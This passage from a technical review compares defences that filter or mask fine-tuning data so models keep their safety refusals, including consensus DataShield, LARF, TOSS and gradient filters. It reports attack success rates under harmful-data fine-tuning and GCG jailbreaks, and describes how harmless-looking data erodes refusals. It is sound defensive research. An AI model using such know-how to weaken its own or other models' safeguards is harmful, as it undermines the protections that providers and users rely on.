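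The models also flag different kinds of task. On Dolly, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 mostly flagged general questions, open questions and brainstorming, while Mistral flagged more information extraction and Gemma-2 more summarising. Zhang and colleagues found information extraction mainly among Dolly's low-risk examples, so a filter based on Mistral would remove some examples that their filter rates as low-risk.

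Averaging helps if each model's score is a noisy estimate of the same risk, but it helps less if an example really is dangerous for Qwen and harmless for Llama, because the average would then be wrong for both. There is some evidence for each. In Li and colleagues' tests of LARF, the examples selected at a model's most sensitive layer differed considerably from those selected at its other layers. The selection can therefore vary within a single model, which looks more like noise than a real difference in risk. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, however, the same Alpaca data did far more damage to Qwen2.5 than to Llama-3, so at least the size of the risk depends on the target model.

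Wu and colleagues also filtered data with one source model at a time. Across four target models, LARF gave ASRs of 20.5% to 30.3% on HEx-PHI with Qwen2.5 as the source and 23.4% to 33.5% with Mistral. The ASR was about three points lower with Qwen2.5 on every target, and the gap was no larger on Qwen3-4B, which belongs to the same family. This suggests that some source models are better at scoring data whatever the target, so a provider that knew the best source could do better by using it alone than by averaging.

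One model can be enough for a useful filter. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to score all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset. They compared each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe answers and removed the 20% that matched most closely. They then trained other models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to each harmful request. The attack success rate (ASR) was lower than after training on all the data, falling from 47.7% to 37% for a larger Qwen3 model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. Removing 20% of the examples based on a language model's judgement of their content hardly changed the ASR.

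Transfer was less reliable in a harder test by the same researchers. They took models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and checked whether gradients could link that code to the models' harmful answers. They measured how often an insecure example scored higher than a secure one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Mistral's gradients gave 0.865 with its own harmful answers and 0.832 with Qwen's. Qwen's gradients gave 0.604 with its own answers but 0.247 with Mistral's, meaning that secure examples usually scored higher than insecure ones. A provider would find it hard to predict which source model will fail like this, so using several reduces the risk of relying on one that does.

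### Scoring an example inside one model

Consensus DataShield uses Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B as its source models. For each one, Wu and colleagues run LARF's layer-sensitivity test but keep the three most sensitive layers (13, 16 and 20 in Llama-3) instead of one. They run a training example through the model, join the last token's hidden states from these layers end to end, and scale the resulting vector to length 1. For Llama-3, this vector has 12,288 numbers.

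The reference set follows LARF's design, and each source model converts it into 100 safe vectors and 100 unsafe ones. Instead of averaging each group, as LARF does, consensus DataShield computes a second-moment matrix for it:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i h_i^\top$$

For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top S v$ is the average squared projection of the reference vectors onto $v$. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the perpendicular directions that capture most of the vectors' squared length. The method keeps the top 16 eigenvectors for the refusals and the top 16 for the harmful answers, and each set spans a subspace.

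Two reference vectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, show what this adds to an average. Their matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.82 & 0.24 \\ 0.24 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. The leading eigenvector, $(0.95, 0.32)$, points the same way as the average of the two vectors and captures 90% of their squared length. The other, $(-0.32, 0.95)$, captures the remaining 10%, which is where the two vectors differ. An average would discard that difference. With real data, too, the leading direction is probably close to the average, because the method does not subtract the average first, as principal component analysis would.

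To score an example with vector $h$, the method measures how much of $h$ lies inside each subspace. If the columns of $U$ are the 16 directions, the alignment is

$$\phi(h, U) = \frac{\lVert UU^\top h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

This is the share of the vector's squared length that falls inside the subspace, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The model's score for the example is the difference between the two alignments:

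$$s(h) = \phi(h, U_{\text{unsafe}}) - \phi(h, U_{\text{safe}})$$

Suppose a model had only three dimensions and $h = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. If the unsafe subspace contains the first and second axes, $h$'s alignment with it is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. If the safe subspace contains the second and third axes, $h$'s alignment with it is $0.36 + 0 = 0.36$. The gap is 0.64.

The second axis belongs to both subspaces, so its contribution of 0.36 cancels and only the first axis affects the result. Features that harmful answers and refusals share cancel in the same way, as they do in Bi-Anchoring. Squaring discards the sign, so $h$ and $-h$ get the same score, whereas LARF's projection would give them opposite ones.

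### From three scores to one

The source models have nothing in common except the scale of their scores. The 17th number in a Llama-3 hidden state has no counterpart in Qwen2.5, whose hidden states do not even have the same length, so averaging the vectors themselves would be meaningless. Each model keeps its own safe and unsafe subspaces, six in total, and gives every example one gap between −1 and 1. The method then averages the gaps from the $K$ source models:

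$$\hat r(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s^{(k)}(z)$$

The word "consensus" in the method's name refers to this average. The method never builds a common representation or a combined subspace.

Wu and colleagues compared the mean with two other rules. Taking the maximum flags an example if any model gives it a high score, while taking the minimum flags it only if all of them do. The rules can rank the same two examples differently:

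| Example | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Under the maximum, A is much riskier than B. Under the minimum, B is much riskier than A. The mean puts them almost level.

The next table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI after the researchers removed 20% of Dolly with each rule and fine-tuned four target models on the rest. None of these targets was used to score the data. For comparison, the table includes random removal and LARF with a single source model.

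| Target model | Random removal | LARF | Minimum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 61.8% | 28.1% | 31.4% | 27.6% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.2% | 19.3% | 22.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.3% | 24.6% | 27.8% | 23.5% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.7% | 18.1% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 5.5% |

Nearly all of the advantage of three models over LARF with one model depended on averaging their scores. Taking the maximum score did at most about one point better than LARF, and taking the minimum did worse. This fits the idea that the models' scores are noisy. The maximum tends to select scores that are too high, and the minimum tends to select ones that are too low, but averaging cancels some of these errors.

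The method averages the raw gaps, so a source model whose gaps vary widely has more influence on the ranking than one whose gaps are similar. Averaging each model's ranks would give the models equal influence, but the researchers do not report trying it.

### Subspaces or single directions

Wu and colleagues filtered the Dolly dataset with four kinds of score to test whether subspaces improve on a single average direction. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI.

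| Score | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3-medium | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe subspace only | 37.8% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
| Safe subspace only | 26.2% | 42.7% | 29.4% |
| Difference between average directions | 19.3% | 28.1% | 18.1% |
| Difference between subspaces | 7.6% | 19.1% | 5.5% |

Scores based on one subspace did badly. Filtering with the unsafe subspace alone left Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B less safe than training on all of Dolly, which gave 34.6% and 31.2%. Bi-Anchoring and LARF also needed both safe and unsafe reference examples. But Reddy and colleagues compared gradients only with unsafe answers and still did better than their own version of Bi-Anchoring, which also used refusals. Their method grouped the unsafe answers into clusters instead of averaging them all, which is another way to avoid relying on a single direction. The drawback was that the filter removed about 40% of the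 examples, including a plain refusal, from two parts of Tulu 3 that teach models how to handle harmful requests.

The drop from 19.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3-4B probably doesn't isolate the effect of using subspaces instead of average directions. The figures for average directions are identical to those for LARF in the main experiment, on both safety benchmarks and for all three target models, so Wu and colleagues apparently reused LARF's results. LARF uses only one source model and one layer, which may account for some of the drop.

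A second experiment gives cleaner evidence because the researchers changed only the number of directions in each subspace, keeping the source models and the scoring rule fixed. As they added directions, the ASR first fell and then rose. Of the sizes they tested, 16 directions worked best across Alpaca and Dolly. With a single direction per subspace, the score would be roughly the difference between two squared cosines, much like LARF's score. The initial drop in ASR therefore suggests that the extra directions carry useful information.

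The later rise also makes sense, because a hundred reference vectors span at most 100 directions, and the later directions increasingly reflect quirks of individual answers. If both subspaces grew to fill the whole space, every example would have a gap of exactly 0. The researchers chose the size of 16 using the two datasets in their main experiment, so the main results may be slightly too favorable.

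Other findings differ on how many directions safety involves. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to control the refusals that come from safety training, while five are not enough to control refusals in general. Subspaces could still help with filtering, because a filter has to recognise all the ways training data might weaken refusals, whereas steering a model needs only one direction that works.

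*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no subspace of the weights or hidden states, in any of its experiments, that captures only safety behaviour. If that is right, the unsafe subspace must also contain features of ordinary helpful answers, so a filter based on it will remove useful data along with the risky examples.

Wu and colleagues' published examples suggest that this happens. Their high-risk examples include a list of physical features that somebody would like to change, a list of signs that a partner is cheating, and five numbered sayings about wisdom and happiness. The low-risk examples include these replies:

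- An answer about recurring dreams begins by explaining that a computer model does not dream.
- An answer about the last time aliens visited the Earth points out that there is no evidence they ever did.
- An answer to whether it would rather be a dragon or the American football player Tom Brady states that it has no personal opinion.

Each of the low-risk answers declines part of the question or corrects its premise. Refusals do something similar, so the score may partly measure this style of answer.

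There are other ways to build a subspace. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that screen content for safety, extracts one subspace from the contrast between harmful and benign inputs. It multiplies the average difference between the two groups by five so that this difference dominates the subspace and the other directions only supplement it. Wu and colleagues did not test this kind of weighting.

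### How many source models

To find out how many source models to use, Wu and colleagues added a fourth, Gemma-2-9B. The ASR generally fell as the number of models grew, but going from three to four lowered the average on HEx-PHI only from 13.38% to 13.08%, or about one answer per target model. A Gemma source might have been expected to help more, since two of the four targets were Gemma models. The researchers settled on three because each additional model has to process the whole dataset.

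The paper describes each of these figures as an average over several combinations of source models. However, 13.38% is also the average of the four Alpaca results in the main experiment, which used only one combination, so the figure may describe that combination alone. If so, it does not show whether another combination of three models would work as well, which a provider would want to know before replacing Llama-3 or Mistral with a newer model.

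### How close together the scores are

Although the score can range from −1 to 1, real examples occupy only a tiny part of that range:

| Dataset | Mean score | Standard deviation | Cut-off for the top 20% | Mean of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Dolly | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.053 |

The toy example's gap of 0.64 would be far outside the range of either dataset. A typical Alpaca example is slightly closer to the harmful answers than to the refusals, perhaps because it complies with a request. The examples the filter removes differ from the average by about 2% of a vector's squared length.

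Small differences in score are not a problem in themselves, because the filter uses only the ranking, but the scores have no natural cut-off. Wu and colleagues see a central mass and a high-risk tail, which they take as support for removing a fixed share. But the figures in the table are also very close to those of a bell curve. A bell curve with Alpaca's mean and standard deviation would put the cut-off for the top fifth at 0.047 and the average score above it at 0.057. There is no sign of a separate group of dangerous examples, so the choice of 20% is a decision about how much data to remove.

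Many examples also score close to the cut-off. If Alpaca's scores follow a bell curve, about 1,300 examples are within 0.001 of it. An error of 0.003 in one source model's gap changes the average by 0.001, which can change whether the filter keeps such an example.

The cut-off had a large effect on the ASR in Reddy and colleagues' experiments with their gradient filter. With Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR was 38% without filtering, 33.7% after removing 10% of Tulu 3, 30.3% after removing 20%, and 39% after removing 40%. At the 40% cut-off, the filter may have been removing examples that helped keep the model safe, since Tulu 3 contains refusals. Wu and colleagues removed safety-related examples from their datasets before filtering, so they may not face the same problem.

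### Errors that all the models share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which studies how to combine language models, uses a simple formula to describe this. It splits the error $Z_j$ of model $j$ into a shared part $U$ and an individual part $\xi_j$:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

Both parts have a variance of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. The average error of $K$ models then has a variance of

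$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

Adding models shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, as this table of the remaining variance shows:

| Correlation between errors | 1 model | 3 models | 4 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Language models' errors can be strongly correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models making rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors on the same questions was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging 15 models' estimates hardly reduced their bias in most tests, although it would have shrunk almost fourfold if their errors had been independent.

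Choosing models from different developers may help, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. In the estimation study, models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Both studies examined answers to questions, so their findings may not apply to errors in risk scores.

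A fourth source model adds only a tiny gain, as the formula predicts when the models share most of their remaining error. Another possible explanation is that the ranking was already about as good as this method can make it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the overlap between the models' choices, since two models may flag the same example because it is dangerous or because they make the same mistake.

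Favouring long answers is a plausible example of a shared mistake. If LARF does so only because the refusals in its reference set are short, every source model would learn the same association from that set, and averaging their scores would not remove it. Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter did not favour long answers. In six of the 11 largest parts of Tulu 3, the answers it removed were at least 20% shorter than those it kept. Gradient scores are themselves biased towards short answers, so this does not prove that long answers are harmless, but it suggests that hidden-state scores agree partly because they share a method.

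All six subspaces come from the same 100 requests, so the reference set is the most direct source of shared error. The 20 categories of request also overlap, with three about illegal activities in general, two about privacy and two about misinformation. If the list omits a kind of harm, none of the subspaces will represent it, however many source models a provider adds.

Li and colleagues, who assembled the reference set, note that its categories largely cover those in HEx-PHI, HarmBench and DirectHarm4. Wu and colleagues kept the reference examples separate from the test requests, but they tested the filter on HEx-PHI and HarmBench, which contain much the same kinds of harm as the reference set. They suggest also testing the filter in medicine, law and finance, where unsafe answers may take other forms. Their experiments varied the layers, the directions, the number of models and the way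 of combining scores, but not the reference set. This matters because Safety Optimal Transport, another filter based on hidden states, failed when its developers changed its safe reference examples.

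## How can a filter find the risky part of a response?

A filter can score each word or token of a response and exclude only the riskiest ones from the training loss. TOSS, the token-level method of Li, Liu and colleagues, masks tokens that are much more probable under a model trained on harmful data than under one trained on useful data. Consensus DataShield masks words at which the hidden states of several models move suddenly towards those of harmful answers. Both scores carry information about safety but also seem to respond to other things. The TOSS score may partly reflect which dataset a token came from, and consensus DataShield may partly pick out unusual words such as surnames.

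### Keeping text in the input but out of the loss

Loss masking gives each response token a switch $m_{i,t}$, which is 1 if the model should learn to produce the token and 0 if it should not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

With every switch at 1, this is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. Suppose a prompt asks how to open a stuck jar, the training answer is "Sure, heat the lid", and a filter masks only "Sure". With invented probabilities, the loss changes as follows:

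| Token | Probability | Ordinary loss | Loss with "Sure" masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| heat | 0.20 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| lid | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Training no longer pushes the model to open with "Sure". The word stays in the input while the model learns to predict "heat", which keeps the sentence coherent but also trains the model to give help after the word "Sure".

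A stricter method would hide the word altogether. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried both options while training models from scratch to lack medical knowledge. They masked the loss on medical tokens in one version, and also replaced those tokens with a placeholder in the other. They note that loss masking preserves the context for the remaining tokens but may let the model form some representation of the masked ones.

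Loss masking can still prevent most of the unwanted learning. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) planted private values such as account numbers and recovery codes in programming data and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on it. They then gave the model roughly the first three-quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations. After ordinary training, the model approximately reproduced the remainder for 66.3% of the values. When the researchers masked the spans with the highest surprise under a reference model, the figure fell to as little as 2.3%.

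A second experiment by Tyagi and colleagues is closer to the problem of refusals because it tested a habit rather than a fact. Each of ten imaginary programmers had a harmless quirk, such as ending every line with a semicolon. The trained model showed the quirk in 23.6% of tasks without masking and 1.3% with it. Masking exactly the right text gave about 1%, while masking the same number of tokens at random gave 8.5%. The researchers caution that a model may still learn masked information from its context or from unmasked copies elsewhere.

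### Judging an unfinished answer

One way to find a risky passage is to run a content classifier on an answer before it is complete. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) introduces a method called STAR-DSS, which shows a classifier the prompt and the first few words of the answer, then adds a few more words and repeats the check. At each step it turns the classifier's raw scores for the labels "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability:

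$$V = \frac{e^{\,\text{logit}_{\text{safe}}}}{e^{\,\text{logit}_{\text{safe}}} + e^{\,\text{logit}_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

STAR-DSS then uses $V$ to weight the loss on the newly added words:

$$V\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1-V)\,\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the original model's, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the KL term. When $V$ is close to 0, the model learns almost nothing from the words themselves, and the KL term keeps it near its original behaviour. Loss masking has no KL term, so a masked word adds nothing to the loss.

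This works for an answer that contains one dangerous paragraph among several harmless ones. It should do little about safety-degrading examples, for the same reason that classifiers miss them when scoring whole examples. A classifier would judge a list of parenting tips safe at every step, so $V$ would stay near 1 and the method would reduce to ordinary fine-tuning.

### TOSS: comparing a harmful model with a useful one

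Li, Liu and colleagues get their signal from two fine-tuned copies of the same safety-aligned model. They train the harmful model on dangerous requests with compliant answers, mostly about crime, violence, abuse and offensive questions. They train the utility model on a small sample of good answers to ordinary instructions. Both copies use LoRA, which keeps the cost down. Each copy then reads the customer's dataset and assigns a probability to every response token, given the text before it. The token's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

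$$S(y_t) = \log p_{\text{harm}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{util}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Some invented examples show how the score behaves:

| Token | Probability under the harmful model | Probability under the utility model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure", before dangerous advice | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| "the", in the middle of a sentence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "D", the answer to a multiple-choice question | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.8 |

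TOSS would mask "Sure" first and "D" last. Common words mostly cancel out because both models expect them.

A token can score highly because harmful training made it more likely or because useful training made it less likely. The original model's probability is not part of the score, but it helps separate these two effects. If the original model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.05, the rise to 0.20 in the harmful model contributes 1.4 to the score of 2.3, and the fall to 0.02 in the utility model contributes 0.9.

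Li, Liu and colleagues found that they needed both the harmful model and the utility model to score tokens. Using only the harmful model improved safety but made the fine-tuned model much less useful, while using only the utility model improved usefulness but not safety.

The score may also reflect where the text came from. The main experiment used SEAL's mixture of SlimOrca and harmful examples from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The harmful model was also trained on Anthropic's red-teaming data, and the utility model on OpenOrca, SlimOrca's source. Each reference model was therefore already fitted to the style of one part of the mixture, and a provider would rarely have reference models that match a customer's data so well.

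Li, Liu and colleagues also tested TOSS on a kind of harm that the harmful model had not been trained on. They removed everything about privacy from that model's training data, then added harmful privacy examples from a different source to the customer's dataset. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 53.0% with TOSS and 87.6% without it. The score therefore carried over to the unfamiliar harm, but the fine-tuned model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. These rates were measured by matching keywords, so they are not comparable with rates from a judge model.

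### Ranking tokens across the whole dataset

TOSS ranks all response tokens in the dataset together by risk and masks the riskiest share, which was 10% in the main experiments. Li, Liu and colleagues also tried masking the riskiest 10% of tokens within each example, but the fine-tuned model was considerably less safe than with the dataset-wide ranking.

A single ranking across all answers can catch more risky tokens than masking a fixed share of each answer, because risky tokens are unevenly distributed. Suppose two answers have 100 tokens each, and one has 18 risky tokens while the other has none. If the filter masks 10% of all tokens, it masks 20. A single ranking can cover all 18 risky tokens and mask only two harmless ones. Masking ten tokens in each answer leaves at least eight risky tokens in the loss and masks at least ten harmless ones. The TOSS experiments showed a similar imbalance.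 The filter masked a much larger share of the tokens in harmful examples, and almost none in many ordinary examples.

Ranking tokens by score also preserves short answers better than masking the first few tokens of every response. In one SlimOrca example, the question is about the purpose of a passage on winter driving, and the answer begins with "D:" and the text of that option. Masking the first five tokens removes the choice from the loss, but TOSS kept those tokens. In other examples, TOSS masked words in the middle and at the end of the answer, including some about breaking into a safe and some with no harmful meaning.

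### TOSS-Pro: improving the harmful model

TOSS depends heavily on the quality of its harmful model. The researchers therefore developed TOSS-Pro, which uses the customer's own dataset to improve that model before the final scoring:

1. Score every token in the dataset with the current harmful model and the utility model.
2. Go down the ranking from the riskiest token and collect the whole example to which each token belongs. Skip tokens from examples already in the collection, and stop at a set number of examples.
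3. Add these examples to the harmful training data and continue training the harmful model on the larger set.
4. Repeat the process, then use the final harmful model to score the tokens and build the mask.

On Llama-3-8B, the win rate on HEx-PHI rose from 87.5% with TOSS to 91.1% after one round of refinement and 93.8% after two. As in SEAL's tests, a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over training on all the data. Adding random examples instead gave 87.4%, so the gain came from choosing risky examples rather than from longer training. Refining the utility model in the same way did not help.

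The rounds matter more when the harmful model starts out weak. Li, Liu and colleagues trained three harmful models for Llama-2-7B on different amounts of data. The table shows the win rates on HEx-PHI.

| Harmful examples in the first round of training | TOSS | TOSS-Pro, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| 1,000 | 56.0% | 74.1% |
| 500 | 43.8% | 73.9% |

With only 500 examples, TOSS was worse than ordinary fine-tuning, but two rounds of refinement closed nearly the whole gap. This was possible because the customer's data contained 22,000 harmful examples for the procedure to find. It has much less to use in a dataset without any. When TOSS was tested without refinement on SlimOrca mixed with identity-shifting and other harmless-looking examples, its win rate on HEx-PHI was only 55.8%.

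### Why token masks travel badly

A provider may want to compute a mask once and use it for several target models. This is difficult if the mask lists token positions, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "malware" as a single token while another splits it into "mal" and "ware". Token positions after that word then no longer match, so a mask on the seventh token may cover different words for different models.

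Li, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by reusing masks only between models with the same tokenizer. They computed a mask with Llama-3-8B and applied it to two smaller Llama-3.2 models. The smaller models had win rates of 69.9% and 66.9% on HEx-PHI, compared with 87.5% for Llama-3-8B. Each win rate uses a different baseline model, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Masks can also work with a different tokenizer if the filter records them as character positions in the original text. The target model then masks every token that overlaps those characters, which can mask slightly too much text. For example, if the filter masks only "ware" in the first model's tokens, a target model that treats "malware" as one token has to mask the whole word.

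A mask can still work despite this imprecision. In a separate experiment, Tyagi and colleagues scored text with GPT-OSS-20B, then used character overlap to transfer the masks to GPT-2, an old model with a different tokenizer. The share of private values that an attacker could extract from GPT-2 fell from 97% to 2%.

Wu and colleagues converted TOSS's masks in the same way and found that they transferred poorly. The token scores themselves seem to depend on the model that produced them. When TOSS used Qwen3-4B both to score Dolly and as the target, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 20.1%. In a transfer test with the same target, it was 42.6% with Qwen2.5 as the source and 45.3% with Mistral, both worse than the 34.6% after training on unfiltered Dolly. Wu and colleagues suggest that differences between tokenizers may be responsible, but Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 use almost the same tokenizer, so the transfer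 between them should have gone well if tokenizers were the main problem.

### Scoring what each segment adds

Consensus DataShield cuts the raw response into segments at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks before any model tokenizes the text, so the segments don't depend on token positions. Each segment is about one word long because the method cuts at every space, although the paper describes the segments as semantic spans. Each source model then reads the prompt and the full response, and the method assigns each segment all the tokens that overlap its characters. Three source models can therefore all score the word "malware" even if each splits it into different tokens.

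For every token, the method computes the gap between the hidden state's alignment with the unsafe and safe subspaces, as it does for whole examples. The gap at position $t$ is $q_t$. Masking the words with the highest gaps would be the obvious next step, but a model's hidden state also reflects everything it has read so far. Once an answer has mentioned something dangerous, the gap can stay high through a series of innocent words. Wu and colleagues therefore score each position by half the change from the previous one:

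$$\Delta q_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(q_t - q_{t-1}\right), \qquad q_0 = 0$$

The factor of one half keeps the result between −1 and 1 but does not affect the ranking. The table shows both scores for an invented sentence in which every word is one token.

| Word | Gap | Half the change |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| describes | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| malware | 0.30 | 0.135 |
| in | 0.28 | −0.010 |
| detail | 0.27 | −0.005 |

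"In" and "detail" look almost as risky as "malware" when the filter considers only the gap, but "malware" alone stands out when it considers the change. The choice of measure affects which words the filter selects across the dataset, because it can select only a limited number. Suppose a word in another answer raises the gap from 0.02 to 0.20. It ranks below "in" and "detail" by the gap, but far above them by the change, where it scores 0.09.

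The change-based score can miss gradual rises in the gap because it gives more weight to sudden ones. If 14 consecutive words each raised the gap by 0.02, the total rise would be 0.28, slightly more than the jump at "malware". But each word would score only 0.01, the same as "It" in the table, so the filter would probably leave the whole passage in the loss.

A segment can contain several tokens, so the method takes the largest change within it. It then averages the result over the $K$ source models:

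$$\hat r(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \max_{t\in T^{(k)}(c)} \Delta q_t^{(k)}$$

where $T^{(k)}(c)$ is the set of tokens that model $k$ uses for segment $c$. If the largest changes for "malware" are 0.135, 0.090 and 0.030 in three source models, its score is 0.085. The method ranks all segments in the dataset together, as TOSS does with tokens, and masks the top 20% by default. Since the budget counts segments, the share of masked tokens can be higher if the filter favours words that tokenizers split into many pieces.

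### What the ablations support

Wu and colleagues compared masks based on the gap with masks based on its change. The ASR was about a third lower with the change on both benchmarks (9.4% versus 14.1% on HarmBench, and 7.7% versus 11.9% on HEx-PHI). This test probably used a different setup from their main experiment, where masking gave HarmBench ASRs of 12.6% to 27.6%, but the comparison within it still favours the change-based score.

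The rule for combining the tokens in a segment had a larger effect. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI for three rules tested on Dolly: the average change, the sum of the changes and the largest change.

| Target model | Average | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 26.5% | 17.4% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.5% | 10.2% | 6.4% |

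These differences are surprisingly large for segments of about one word. If every source model treats a word as a single token, all three rules give it the same score. The scores can differ only for words that at least one tokenizer splits, which are mostly long words, rare words and names. The entire difference between the columns must therefore come from how the filter ranks those words against the rest.

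Wu and colleagues expected averaging to dilute short risky spans, which is plausible. They also expected summing to favour long segments, but this does not follow from their formula. When a filter adds up successive changes, the intermediate values cancel, so the sum is half the difference between the gap at the end of the segment and the gap just before the segment, and length alone does not increase it.

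Scoring a word by its largest change favours words with many tokens, because each token is another chance for a high value. Suppose a surname has two tokens and the gap before it is 0.05. The gap rises to 0.15 at the first token and falls to 0.06 at the second. Halving these changes gives 0.05 and −0.045. Their average is 0.0025 and their sum is 0.005, but the largest is 0.05. The winning rule uses the largest, so it gives the surname a high score even though the gap ends almost where it began.

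The choice of text splitter made little difference. Wu and colleagues replaced their own splitter with those from two standard language-processing packages, NLTK and spaCy. For any one target model, the ASRs differed by at most 2.3 points on HEx-PHI and 3.0 points on HarmBench, and no splitter was consistently best. Much of this variation could be chance, since results for the standard version differed by up to 1.3 points between this test and the main experiment. All three splitters produce segments of about one word, so the comparison does not test masking whole phrases or sentences.

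The segment experiments also give better evidence for subspaces than the experiments on whole examples. In the whole-example experiments, the figures for average directions appear to come from LARF. LARF does not score segments, so the researchers must have run their own test of average directions for the segment comparison. On HEx-PHI, replacing average directions with subspaces lowered the ASR from 18.5% to 6.5% for Qwen3-4B, from 24.3% to 12.1% for Phi-3-medium and from 16.7% to 6.4% for Gemma-3-12B. Averaging the source models' scores again worked much better than taking their maximum or minimum. Reading one layer or five sometimes gave a lower ASR than reading the standard three.

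### Which words the filter masks

Wu and colleagues show which segments were masked in three answers. One lists three opera arias, another recommends five burger restaurants in Chicago, and the third extracts the names of partners at an investment firm from a passage. None of the answers contains anything harmful, so the masked words are harmless in themselves.

In the answer about the investment firm, the masked words include several names, such as "O'Farrell" and "Weiss", and the words "partners" and "and", but the names "Jeff Jordan" and "Chris Dixon" still count toward the loss. It is hard to see how learning to write "Weiss" could weaken a model's refusals more than learning to write "Dixon".

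One possible explanation is that the score partly measures surprise. An unexpected word gives new information, so the model's hidden state may move a long way, and some of that movement could happen to be towards the unsafe subspace. Taking the largest change would strengthen this effect for surnames that tokenizers split into pieces.

Masking surprising words could protect a model even if they are unrelated to safety. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, used no information about harm and masked every token to which the original model gave a probability below 0.4. This removed 20% to 24% of the tokens from the loss, close to consensus DataShield's budget. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on Python problems reduced its scores on other tasks, such as mathematics and science questions, by an average of 34.7%. With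 the mask, the reduction was 0.2%, and the model also did better on the Python problems.

Wu, Tam and colleagues attribute this to smaller changes in the weights. Unlikely tokens contribute most to the loss, so masking them keeps the weights closer to their original values. The model might keep its refusals for the same reason, particularly if Wang and colleagues are right that safety falls sharply only after the weights have changed enough.

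Surprise probably isn't the whole explanation, however. When Wu and colleagues scored examples only by their alignment with the unsafe subspace, the ASR of Phi-3-medium on HEx-PHI was 48.5%. It was 12.1% when they subtracted alignment with the safe subspace. This choice should have mattered less if the filter only detected large movements in the hidden state. Surprise and risk can also coincide. Tyagi and colleagues found that a risky answer was more surprising to a reference model than a safer one 89% of the time for medical advice and 66% of the time for insecure code, compared with 50% expected by chance.

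A direct test would be to mask the 20% of words to which the original model assigns the lowest probability, then compare the resulting attack success rate (ASR) with consensus DataShield's. Wu and colleagues compared their method only with TOSS and random masking, and random masking leaves most of these low-probability words in the loss.

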